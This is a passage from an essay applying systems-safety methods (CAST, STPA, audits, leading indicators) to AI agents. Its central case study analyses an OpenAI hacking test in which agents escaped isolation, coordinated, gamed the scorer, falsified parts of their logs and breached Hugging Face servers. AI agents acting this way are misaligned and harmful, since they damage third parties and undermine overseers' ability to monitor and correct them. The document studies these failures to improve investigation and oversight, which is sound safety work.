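5. Recommend changes, make someone responsible for each, and check whether they work.

Along the way, the analyst writes down every question that the facts don't yet answer. Ecosyste.ms suggests checking for hindsight bias by looking for the words "should have", "could have" and "if only".

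A search for one root cause often stops much earlier than CAST does. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, explain that simple versions of root cause analysis in hospitals relied on brainstorming or on asking "why?" five times. Practitioners often settled on one cause or a few, and many analyses ended at a human error. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls this "root cause seduction" and compares the result to a game of whack-a-mole, in which an organisation fixes symptoms and has the same accident again. More careful versions look for deeper conditions, and Wong and Pawlicki accept that they can improve safety, so they differ from CAST partly in degree.

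*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that a company with an existing STPA could start a CAST investigation quickly after a serious incident, because both methods use the same kind of control structure. OpenAI's report does not mention an existing STPA, so this analysis has to build the control structure from the events.

### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit a given weakness in software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the test safe. Agents could still fetch software packages from an internal service, which many test and training runs shared.

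No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some were probably impossible because their weaknesses could not be exploited. The unsolved tasks seem to have mattered a great deal, since they made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

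According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI started experiments on 8 July that launched tens of thousands of agents. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered one another. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent found and shared working Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

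In this analysis, the loss is an outside company's loss of control over some of its systems and private data. Two hazards led to it. The test environment let agents act on computers outside the test, and it let agents in separate runs share what they knew. Inverting these hazards gives two safety constraints. A third is that if an agent gets out, somebody must notice and stop it before it harms anyone else.

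The analyst also has to choose a boundary. This analysis includes only OpenAI, but the agents also exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. A full study would examine those weaknesses and the supplier of the package service.

### Earlier warning signs

OpenAI had several signals before and after the attack. The table includes only those that its staff had at the time:

| Date | Signal | Response |
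|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and some forbidden internet access | The report describes none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, repaired it, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
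| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

After the alarm of 5 July, responders found and closed a weakness in the package service, but by 8 July agents were online again through a different one. An investigator looking for one root cause on 6 July could have named the first weakness and recommended the repair that OpenAI made, which did not stop agents from getting online again.

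The alert of 19 July was also partly due to luck. OpenAI explains that agents triggered it by interfering with the company's own infrastructure, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. If they had left that infrastructure alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in an intrusion that Hugging Face had already announced.

### What each controller knew

The control structure has leaders at the top, who set rules and decide whether work continues. Below them, training and evaluation teams choose tasks and rewards, an infrastructure team runs the test environment, and on-call responders investigate alerts. The agents are at the bottom and act on the test machines. OpenAI has not described its organisation in this detail, so these roles are simplified, and one person may have held several.

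| Controller | Responsibility | Feedback received | Feedback missing | Likely belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Solve the task within the test | Failed attempts, other agents' messages | Whether the task was possible, how the scorer worked | Passing would require fooling the scorer |
| Training team | Reward only acceptable ways of succeeding | Whether a task ended in success | How often success came from breaking bounds | The model was learning useful persistence |
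| Evaluation team | Set workable tasks and keep the test safe | Scores | Which tasks were impossible, what agents did when stuck | Isolation made up for the missing safeguards |
| Infrastructure team | Keep agents offline and apart | Direct connections blocked | Misuse of the shared service | Blocking direct access was enough |
| On-call responders | Recognise danger and get it stopped | An alert that they traced to a hacking test | A clear rule for misbehaving agents | The activity did not require a halt |
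| Incident leaders | Decide when it is safe to resume | Evidence of a break-in, news of the repair | The significance of agents working together | The repair had closed the gap |

The beliefs in the last column are mostly inferences. The agents' beliefs are the best supported, because investigators could read the reasoning the agents wrote while working. That reasoning may be incomplete, but it is better evidence than the confessions that agents at Replit and PocketOS wrote after the damage.

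That reasoning relied on a wrong process model. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Much of the agents' joint work aimed to get past the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about it.

The decision on 27 June is easier to understand from the responders' position. A hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, so tracing a suspicious signal to such a test would seem to explain it innocently. The researchers would also have lost their results if the run had been stopped. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, so this explanation is a guess. However, OpenAI says it is now developing triggers for escalating misbehaviour by models, which suggests that the responders had no clear ones in June.

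On 5 and 6 July, the leaders knew that something had compromised an important service, and they had a repair. OpenAI writes that the agents' message exchange and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders. Without that information, the incident looked like a software weakness, and repairing the weakness was a reasonable response.

A control structure drawn from OpenAI's documents would also have missed a controller, an agent that began assigning work to others and eventually directed hundreds of them. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of the assignments that agents gave one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. No person had given the agent this authority or received feedback about how it was using it.

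### Flaws in the structure as a whole

One group at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages in late May, and another saw this on 27 June. A week later, leaders still did not understand what it meant. Each group knew part of what was happening, and nobody seems to have been responsible for combining what they knew. OpenAI concedes that this kind of behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team naturally looks for the weakness an intruder used, while an alignment team would investigate what led the model to use it.

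Training and the environment also influenced each other. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that agents had been rewarded for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. One agent copied a hidden reference answer and received full credit. Such probing became more common over part of one run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication did not become much more frequent overall, but serious forms of it, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

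The research model had also trained during weeks when agents could reach one another and the internet through the package service. A gap in the environment in May could therefore produce learned behavior in the model by July, and repairing the gap did not remove that behavior. Rasmussen's idea of drift concerned people who adapt their work to save effort. Something similar seems to have happened to the model within weeks, because training rewarded it.

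OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding work and had paid less attention to research runs, even though the agents in these tests were the ones working without the usual safeguards. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company made this estimate already knowing which behaviour to look for.

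CAST also covers money, deadlines and culture. Hacking tests resumed two days after responders discovered the break-in, which could reflect pressure to get results or confidence in the repair. OpenAI's report does not discuss the reason.

### Unsafe interaction or misaligned model

The package service is one reason to call this an unsafe interaction. It had to reach outside sources to be useful, and Wijk and colleagues understood that its makers had not specifically designed it to keep users apart. This design would be harmless in an ordinary office, but it became dangerous when thousands of persistent agents shared the service and many had impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues also think the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it had run for a very long time.

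OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that a model's surroundings make a large difference. When the company gave models the instructions and software it uses in its products, their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by up to a factor of 100. These results are preliminary and come from the company's own tests. Even a hundredfold reduction can leave a problem at this scale. If 2% of 30,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, six would still do so, and one agent's discovery was enough to start the attack on Hugging Face.

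The case for misalignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developer did not intend, is at least as good. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message exchange during the attack quickly took part. Poor network controls would be little excuse for a person who did a job knowing it was wrong.

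There were also ordinary component failures. The package service granted administrator rights when it should not have, which is a fault under any specification.

The incident was therefore both an unsafe interaction and a failure of alignment, made possible by software faults. The collective attack fits the definition of an emergent hazard well, because testing agents one at a time could not have revealed hundreds of them sharing discoveries, dividing up work and giving up their own tasks for the group. The willingness of individual agents to break out does not fit the definition, because such testing could have revealed their attempts to escape. A single agent had tried to get online in a training run on 8 May.

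STAMP can describe the misalignment by treating training as another control loop. The reward measured whether a task had succeeded but not whether the method was acceptable, so training reinforced the wrong behaviour. This description is useful because it identifies the missing feedback, but it could make the problem sound easier than it is. Recognising an unacceptable method is hard, and OpenAI notes that people sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut.

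OpenAI's conclusion also combines the two. OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in an outlier scenario, caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal. Its chapter on security adds unknown software weaknesses and indirect routes through the network.

It is doubtful that the incident was a rare coincidence. Over a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved by any model, OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. As far as OpenAI knows, the outcome was unprecedented, but the conditions behind it were part of routine work. Preventing a repeat would mostly be enough if the incident was a coincidence, but if these conditions were common, OpenAI has to expect other combinations of them.

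### What to change

OpenAI plans changes at most levels of the control structure. It is adding independent layers of network isolation, replacing or restricting shared services, and extending its monitoring of reasoning, aiming to cover every run in which a model has tools. It will set thresholds for stepping in during training and specify who may pause a run.

The most important change may be a new rule for alerts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a serious warning sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A responder now needs a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June a responder needed a reason to stop it. The two limits add up to an hour, much less than the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems.

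But a hacking test will set off many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one agent in a thousand, a launch of 30,000 agents would produce 30 false alarms, and checking them for half an hour each would take 15 hours of staff time. Responders with that much to check may start dismissing alarms quickly. OpenAI could reduce this workload by launching fewer agents at once, though its tests would then take longer.

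The analysis suggests two further changes that OpenAI's plan does not emphasise. The first is to give agents an approved way to report that a task seems impossible, and credit when they are right. This would remove one reason to cheat, but some agents would give up on tasks they could have solved, so the test would underestimate their abilities. OpenAI could limit that problem by running the unsolved tasks separately, with stricter isolation.

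The second concerns restarting after a break-in. OpenAI could resume with a small number of agents and watch them closely before launching thousands. A small run might miss rare behaviour and would delay results, but any escape would involve fewer agents.

CAST requires someone to check later that such changes work, which is partly a job for routine audits.

The two accounts disagree about why the agents attacked, which affects the remedy. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Hiding the solutions better would remove much of the motive OpenAI describes, but agents that wanted to understand the scorer would still have had a reason to attack. Wijk and colleagues' account seems more convincing, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

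### The evidence an investigator needs

An AI agent can leave far more evidence than a pilot or a plant operator. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell and colleagues ask for logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. They note that incident reports based on public information leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. They want developers to keep this material and give it to investigators who ask.

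By that standard, Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They received the message archive and about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. But even at an hour each, these extremely long transcripts would have taken one person more than seven months of full-time work to read. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

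The logs were not fully trustworthy. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but the discrepancy shows why investigators need a copy of the logs that no agent can alter.

The larger gap for CAST is in evidence about people. An analyst cannot tell from logs of the agents' actions why on-call staff let a run continue. That requires records of who told whom what, what the staff could see, and what rules they were working under. The analyst would normally interview them as well.

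### Who investigates

Ecosyste.ms recommends that investigators be independent of the managers of the group where the events occurred, and report to someone more senior. OpenAI's investigation partly meets this recommendation. The company hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and its safety committees reviewed the work. But OpenAI wrote the only detailed account of its own decisions.

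Wijk and colleagues disclose several limits on their review. OpenAI set the period it covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The review excluded the earlier training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their own report, but they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

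They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They also admit they worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation will have this worry, however honest they are.

There is therefore strong outside evidence about the bottom row of the control structure but little about the levels above it. In the Überlingen case, by contrast, a public body examined the air traffic controller's employer as well as events in the cockpit, and found that the employer had tolerated risky staffing for years. A similarly independent investigator of AI incidents could question OpenAI's managers about the restart on 7 July.

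In a compulsory investigation, staff who fear blame may hide information, and company lawyers may advise them to say little. Aviation reduces this problem by separating safety investigations from decisions about liability, and investigations of AI incidents would probably need the same separation. Voluntary access did produce a good deal of information in this case, and Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent.

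An independent investigator could begin with the questions this analysis leaves open:

- Whom did the team that saw agents exchanging messages in May tell, and what happened next?
- Why did the on-call staff advise on 27 June that the run could continue?
- Who approved the restart on 7 July, and did they know about either earlier sighting?
- Had anyone told the evaluation team that some tasks might be impossible?
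- Did deadlines affect any of these decisions?

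## Auditing a connected AI system in use

Before any accident happens, an auditor can ask a company that uses AI agents whom a team tells if it sees agents exchanging messages, and who may stop a run.

### What a STAMP audit checks

STPA gives a company a list of safety constraints and a control structure that should enforce them. An audit based on STAMP checks whether that structure still works. For each constraint, the auditor asks who is responsible, what command they can give, what feedback shows them that it worked, and what evidence shows that the whole control loop still works. The first three questions follow standard management principles. Leveson associates responsibility with the controller, authority with its commands, and accountability largely with its feedback.

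Suppose that a company has put the meeting assistant into service, with a separate program that checks its emails. An audit might find this:

| Constraint | Who is responsible | Command | Feedback | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-1: disclose details only to people entitled to them | The engineer who maintains the checking program | Block an email or change a rule | A log of sent and blocked emails | This month the program blocked a test email about an invented private event |
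| SC-2: keep attendees' expectations and the calendar in agreement | The agent | Send a notice | None, because no tool reports failed deliveries | None |
| SC-3: keep every commitment at its correct time | The user | Reject a proposed move | The proposal on screen | None, because nobody has checked whether the user reads proposals |
| SC-4: stop agents from reversing one another's changes | Nobody | None | None | None |

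Only the privacy constraint passes. The company has no way of knowing whether the assistant has ever sent a wrong notice.

The second column needs to name a particular person or program. The *STPA Handbook* warns that "If everyone is responsible for safety, then nobody is." The person also needs a command that works. Lemkin was responsible for the freeze on his Replit app, but he could impose it only by typing an instruction to the agent, which ignored it.

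The last column is there because a control can stop working without its user noticing. On the night of the Überlingen collision, maintenance work had disabled the audible alarm that warns air traffic controllers of a conflict, and the controller on duty did not know it was off. Any diagram of the control structure would still have shown the alarm, and only a test that night would have revealed that it was silent.

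### Why tests and documents are not enough

Developers often test a model by giving it many prompts and grading the answers. If the assistant writes 1,000 test emails and leaks nothing, the developer can be about 95% confident that the leak rate is below 3 in 1,000. For a service that sends 5,000 emails a day, that still allows up to 15 leaks a day. The test also doesn't show whether anyone would notice a leak or could stop the next one. An auditor still needs tests like this, because the four questions don't measure failure rates.

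Auditors may be tempted to inspect documents instead of working controls because documents are easier to inspect. According to Leveson, Dutch inspectors visited Shell's Moerdijk site every year but mainly confirmed that Shell had the right written procedures, with a few spot checks on whether staff used them. The inspectors either did not notice or did not react when Shell departed from its own safety management system.

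According to the handbook, the American navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, certifies a system only on verifiable evidence from observations, measurements or tests. Under that rule, a manager's statement that the email filter works would not count, but a record of the filter blocking a test message would.

The handbook also advises assessors to look for evidence that a design is unsafe, because people who set out to show that it is safe tend to notice whatever supports that conclusion. The inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found this problem in the safety review, which had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe.

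An audit also needs its own feedback, in which somebody must act on each finding and show the auditor the result. Two years before the disaster at Bhopal, an audit reported that many safety devices, including alarms and the gas scrubber, were broken or inadequate. It also noted most of the practices that later led directly to the accident, but Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone corrected these problems.

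### Assumptions as warning signs

An annual audit can miss a change made the week after it, so safety engineers also look for leading indicators, which are signs that the risk of an accident is rising. The chemical industry has tried general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs and small leaks, without much success. Collecting more data does not necessarily help either. Before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was gathering 600 measurements every month, and none helped predict the loss.

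These examples come from *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015), which suggests monitoring the assumptions behind a system's own hazard analysis. Leveson borrowed the idea from RAND, a research organisation that had developed a similar planning method for the US Army. She uses "leading indicator" to mean a warning that an assumption has failed or is weakening.

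She illustrates this with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system aboard both aircraft at Überlingen. Its designers assumed that airliners fly at up to 600 knots, so two could approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. Many of the system's calculations depend on these figures, so engineers should redo those calculations if aircraft become faster or traffic becomes denser.

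The designers also assumed that airlines would train pilots to follow TCAS when it contradicted the air traffic controller. The airline whose crew followed the controller had for a long time not trained its pilots to do this, and apparently nobody had the job of checking.

For each indicator, Leveson would have the analyst record four things:

- the assumption
- how to check it
- when to check it
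- what to do if it no longer holds

Choosing the response in advance is important because people tend to explain away bad news that conflicts with their deadlines. For the same reason, she suggests that someone outside the project may need to do the monitoring.

Not every assumption needs constant checking. Designers can enforce some of them, as Replit did when it separated development databases from live ones. They can also prepare for an assumption to fail, for example by keeping a backup elsewhere. For the rest, Leveson uses signposts, which are events that the designers agree in advance will trigger a check.

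Leveson's most debatable advice is to ignore probability when choosing which assumptions to monitor, and to ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She advises this because accident investigators often find that someone had identified the hazard and dismissed it as too unlikely. But almost any assumption about a language model could plausibly fail, so this test rules out very few. Leveson would then rank the remaining assumptions by the severity of the hazard. A manager with twenty severe hazards and time for only ten checks will probably still have to guess which hazards are more likely.

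The list may be manageable in practice. When analysts applied an early version of the method to NASA's safety management, they found 250 risks, but most did not need continual monitoring. In a trial of a related method at a drinking water plant, Ioannis Dokas and colleagues identified 43 warning signs. Staff were already using six of them and considered 14 of the 43 important enough to add to the plant's safety system.

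That is decent evidence that the method can find signs that experienced staff value, but it doesn't show that any of those signs gave warning of an accident. Leveson recorded the assumptions behind TCAS without unreasonable effort, though she calls this experience anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluations.

### Changes that should reopen the analysis

At Moerdijk, the composition of the catalyst changed over many years. A company can change the model behind its agent in an afternoon. The table applies Leveson's method to the meeting assistant, with six changes that should each trigger a check:

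| Change | Assumption at risk | Warning sign | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | The model writes notices as it did in testing | The version number changes | Repeat the tests before the agent sends live email |
| New tool | Email is the only way for private details to get out | The agent has a tool that is not in the analysis | Keep the tool off until an analyst has added its commands |
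| Wider permissions | The agent can change only one person's calendar | Its access token allows more than that | Replace the token and find out who issued it |
| Longer memory | Each task starts without text from earlier ones | Saved notes contain event details | Stop loading the notes until an analyst has studied their effects |
| Second agent | Only one agent moves meetings | Two automated accounts change the same event | Pause both and let the organiser decide |
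| Faster approvals | The user reads each proposal | Approval comes sooner than anyone could read the text | Hold the action and reduce the number of requests |

At 240 words a minute, a person needs 30 seconds to read a 120-word email. If the user approves it after three seconds, they have not read all of it. One quick approval means little, since the user may have been expecting that email. But if most approvals in a week are this fast, the company should stop counting the approval step as a control.

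Slow approvals can be a warning too. After the loss of Columbia, NASA set up an independent authority to approve technical decisions. Leveson suggests watching for an increase in the time the authority takes, because engineers who wait too long may start to work around it. A company could therefore set both a lower and an upper limit on approval times for its agents.

Model updates are harder to detect if a provider changes a model without changing its name. If the provider allows it, a company can stay on a fixed version. It would then miss improvements, such as better resistance to planted instructions, so it should plan to test and adopt new versions.

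A change to an alarm should also trigger a check. When the managers at Bhopal turned off the refrigeration, somebody raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed the chance of an early warning. A developer could easily do something similar by raising an agent's email limit because the agent keeps reaching it.

A team that adds a tool every week cannot repeat the whole STPA each time. If the analyst has linked each assumption to the constraints that depend on it, the team can recheck only the constraints whose assumptions the new tool affects. A new calculator might affect none, while a new chat tool would affect every constraint on private data. The team should still repeat the full analysis periodically, because a partial check can miss an interaction that nobody had linked, which is the kind of hazard STPA is meant to find.

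### An early trial on three AI systems

Dobbe (2022) argued for applying STPA to AI safety. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tried it on three AI systems. The first was a Dutch warning system, then in development, that used linear regression to predict a dangerous infection in premature babies. The second was a Canadian project for an insulin pump that would learn the right dose for each patient. The third was a group of text-to-image models that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

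The analysis of each system used three control structures, covering different parts of its development and use. A common organisational problem was missing feedback between teams. Model developers often used a dataset that another team had collected earlier, and had no way to tell that team about problems. In the storyboard case, an analyst set safety requirements for the training data and a product manager passed them to the data scientists, but the analyst got no feedback on whether the data met them. An auditor who asked the third of the four questions would have found this gap.

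Drawing the control structure also raised the question of who controls whom. If doctors are allowed to ignore the infection warning, they control how the hospital uses it. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the software constrains them. Even with identical software, the hospital would bear much more responsibility for a false alarm in the second case.

They also found possible mistakes that a test of the finished model could miss. The team preparing the infection data might include a measurement that already reflects a doctor's suspicion. The model could then score well on past records but be much less useful on the ward, where it is supposed to warn of an infection before any doctor suspects one.

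Rismani and colleagues argue that analysts can use the same diagrams to monitor a system as it changes. For example, when the insulin software adapts to a patient, analysts can record the adaptation as a change in the software's process model. This seems plausible, but the study includes no case in which an analyst detected a later change this way.

The study is better evidence that the method can be applied to AI than that it makes AI safer. The lead author carried out the analyses. The infection system analysis relied mainly on one preliminary meeting and a published paper, while the storyboard analysis drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. None of the three systems was an AI agent in the sense used here. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that a diagram of commands and feedback doesn't show well how people collaborate, and that a company could use a careless analysis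 to give false assurance.

All nine diagrams were about particular products. Ayvali (2025) describes applying STPA to the AI development process more broadly, which could help an auditor examining how a company builds its models.

### What developers and regulators ask for

An auditor can check assumptions only if somebody has written them down. The leading AI developers all publish safety frameworks, but in September 2025 *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reported that these frameworks mentioned workshops, discussions and expert forecasts without describing a systematic way to find hazards. Developers revise their frameworks often, so an auditor should check the current version. A company might also have a better method than the one it publishes.

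*The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils* (Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo, 2024) proposes tools that would help regulators trace an AI system's actions to a particular organisation. The first step would be to establish what the system is, who controls it and what that controller is responsible for. This is difficult when agents from different companies share a calendar, as Ana's and Carl's did. The proposal is a set of workshop slides about planned work and contains no results.

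Companies could use STPA under a law that does not name it. Chatzimichailidou and colleagues point out that European railways must follow a common process for managing risk, but that the process does not prescribe particular techniques. Engineers have already used STPA within it. Under a similar law, an AI company could also choose a much weaker method, such as a short workshop.

A regulator could instead specify what the company has to demonstrate. For each safety constraint, the company would name the person responsible and show the command, the feedback and a recent test of the whole loop. This would take more of the company's time than sending documents, and the regulator would need enough skilled staff to watch some of the tests. Leveson thinks Dutch inspectors relied so heavily on Shell's paperwork partly because they had limited resources.

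## How well the methods work

A regulator who wants AI companies to use STPA needs evidence that it finds hazards other methods miss. Most of the comparisons below favour STPA. But people who developed or taught it took part in several of them, and nearly all the comparisons concern aircraft, cars, factories or data centres rather than AI agents.

### The main alternatives

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part of a system could fail and what would follow, and often score how severe, likely and detectable each failure is. This finds weak parts early but handles interactions poorly, because every entry starts with a single part going wrong.

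To build a fault tree, an analyst puts an unwanted event at the top, works back to its possible causes, and joins them with "and" and "or". If a gas release requires both a stuck valve (a 1% chance) and a failed alarm (2%), and the two are independent, the chance of a release is 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 5,000. A fault tree can include only the interactions the analyst has already thought of. Song (2012), in *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis*, argues that FMEA and fault trees are both poorly suited to complex software because they rely on direct chains of cause and effect.

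The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is the most common hazard analysis method in the process industries, according to the consultancy Primatech. A team divides a plant into sections, such as pipes and vessels, and applies guide words like "no", "more" and "less" to the flow, temperature or pressure in each. For "more pressure", the team brainstorms what could raise the pressure, what would happen next and which safeguards would help. Because the team looks for deviations and not just failures, it can find hazards in which nothing has broken. The team is more likely to miss a flaw in the design, because a plant that follows a bad design isn't deviating from it.

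Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often each outcome will occur by combining fault trees with event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial event. Managers can compare these estimates. But the analyst can count only the sequences included in the trees, and the figures for software are often guesses.

Erik Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) starts from a system's functions rather than its failures. The analyst describes each function by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and control, then asks how ordinary variations in several functions could combine into a large effect. Like STPA, FRAM examines interactions, but it leads less directly to a rule about a particular command.

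For the meeting assistant that leaked a medical appointment, the methods would prompt quite different questions. The last column is a judgement and not the result of a trial:

| Method | Question about the assistant | Would it reveal the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How could the email tool fail? | Probably not, because the email tool works |
| Fault tree | How could private details reach Bob? | Yes, if the analyst thinks of the calendar as a source |
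| HAZOP | What if an email carries more information than intended? | Yes, if the team treats information as a flow |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | How often would each known cause lead to a leak? | Only if the leak is already in the trees |
| FRAM | What if the calendar returns more detail than usual? | Probably |

A good HAZOP team could therefore find this leak, even though HAZOP was developed for pipes and vessels. STPA has the advantage that its table of commands makes the analyst consider the email, whereas the HAZOP team has to decide to treat information as something that flows through the system, like a liquid.

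### The fertiliser plant study

Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP exist. The one she rates highest, published by Jamal and colleagues in 2022, concerns a system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a HAZOP team led by facilitators with decades of experience produced 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, control actions and procedures. Independent reviewers looked for gaps in the results. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the HAZOP team had not identified the need to cut off the seal gas supply when a unit called the methanator tripped.

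A second team then applied STPA to the same system. They did not know about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened. They had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time, which suggests under a quarter of the person-hours. They were also less familiar with the system. Even so, they anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that followed it.

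The second team did not know about the fire, which makes this much better evidence than an ordinary analysis after an accident. But the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so the comparison could not have favored HAZOP. Suppose each method finds 90% of hazards and misses the rest independently of the other. Among accidents that a HAZOP failed to predict, HAZOP scores 0% by definition and STPA scores 90%. Researchers who started with accidents that an STPA had failed to predict would get the opposite result. A fair comparison would need both kinds of case, or a system chosen before anyone knew what would go wrong.

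Leveson also doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made, so it is hard to judge how much the company would have had to read to find the important one. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, appears to have co-written the study. I would still count the result in STPA's favour, because the team found a real, missing requirement without a hint.

### A trial by aviation authorities

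Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe a broader evaluation sponsored by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Specialists from American, European and Brazilian authorities, the international body ICAO and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods. The organisers then revealed problems that had appeared in service, which neither group had known about. The participants had found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked.

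More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so they knew the standard methods well. They concluded that STPA was better at bringing out assumptions about software and about how people would behave. Most also believed it would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice. That opinion is weak evidence, because they all knew about the 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

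About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with specialists from the other bodies. The project did not cover a full aircraft certification. Thomas and Van Houdt based their findings on surveys and evaluations by the participants, not on a count of hazards found and missed. Both had a stake in the outcome, since Thomas had co-written the STPA handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

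Better evidence may be slow to appear because a manufacturer that tries STPA and discovers a new problem has little reason to tell a regulator that doesn't require the method. Disclosure could delay certification and invite scrutiny that a competitor using the old methods would escape. Some of STPA's best results, and perhaps its worst, may therefore never be published.

### Comparisons with students and a car system

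In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, of the University of Stuttgart, published a controlled experiment in which 21 students used FMEA, fault trees and STPA to analyze train doors, anti-lock brakes and the collision-avoidance system TCAS. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements, but it took the inexperienced students longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

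An experiment like this avoids the bias of choosing a case where one method is already known to have failed. But students may struggle with methods that experts use easily. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also develop software for STPA, so they are not entirely neutral.

Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on a car's forward collision avoidance system and reported in 2019 that the two gave similar results. This is the least favourable comparison for STPA here. A study of one car system cannot settle how the methods compare, but the result is a reminder that experienced engineers don't apply FMEA mechanically. Someone filling in a worksheet about a brake sensor may well notice that the software mishandles the sensor's reading.

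Leveson's general answer to unfavourable comparisons of STPA with HAZOP is that the HAZOP teams are usually expert, while the STPA teams are often new to their method and apply it badly. This is plausible, and she admits that the published comparisons have other weaknesses. But people could use her explanation to excuse almost any bad result, unless researchers decide who counts as qualified before they see the findings.

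### Google's pilot

Google's systems are a closer match for AI agents than chemical plants are, because they consist almost entirely of software. Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas reported the company's pilot in 2021. According to *STPA & AI Control* (Mylius, 2025), two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months, and Google thinks their findings could have prevented four serious incidents.

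If part-time meant half-time, this took about five person-months, which is little effort compared with four serious outages at a company with billions of users. But "could have prevented" is a judgement about events that did not happen, and an engineer who already knows how an outage unfolded can easily see a resemblance to it in a general finding. A finding also prevents an outage only if somebody reads it, believes it and repairs the system in time.

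*Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* gives a more concrete example of what the method looks for. One program received bad feedback from another and scheduled an unsafe action for 30 days later. Indicators showed that the action was coming, but no engineer was monitoring them, and it caused an outage. The bad feedback and the unmonitored indicators were both faults in the feedback. Holthaus, who wrote the paper, says software developers spend much less time designing feedback than commands.

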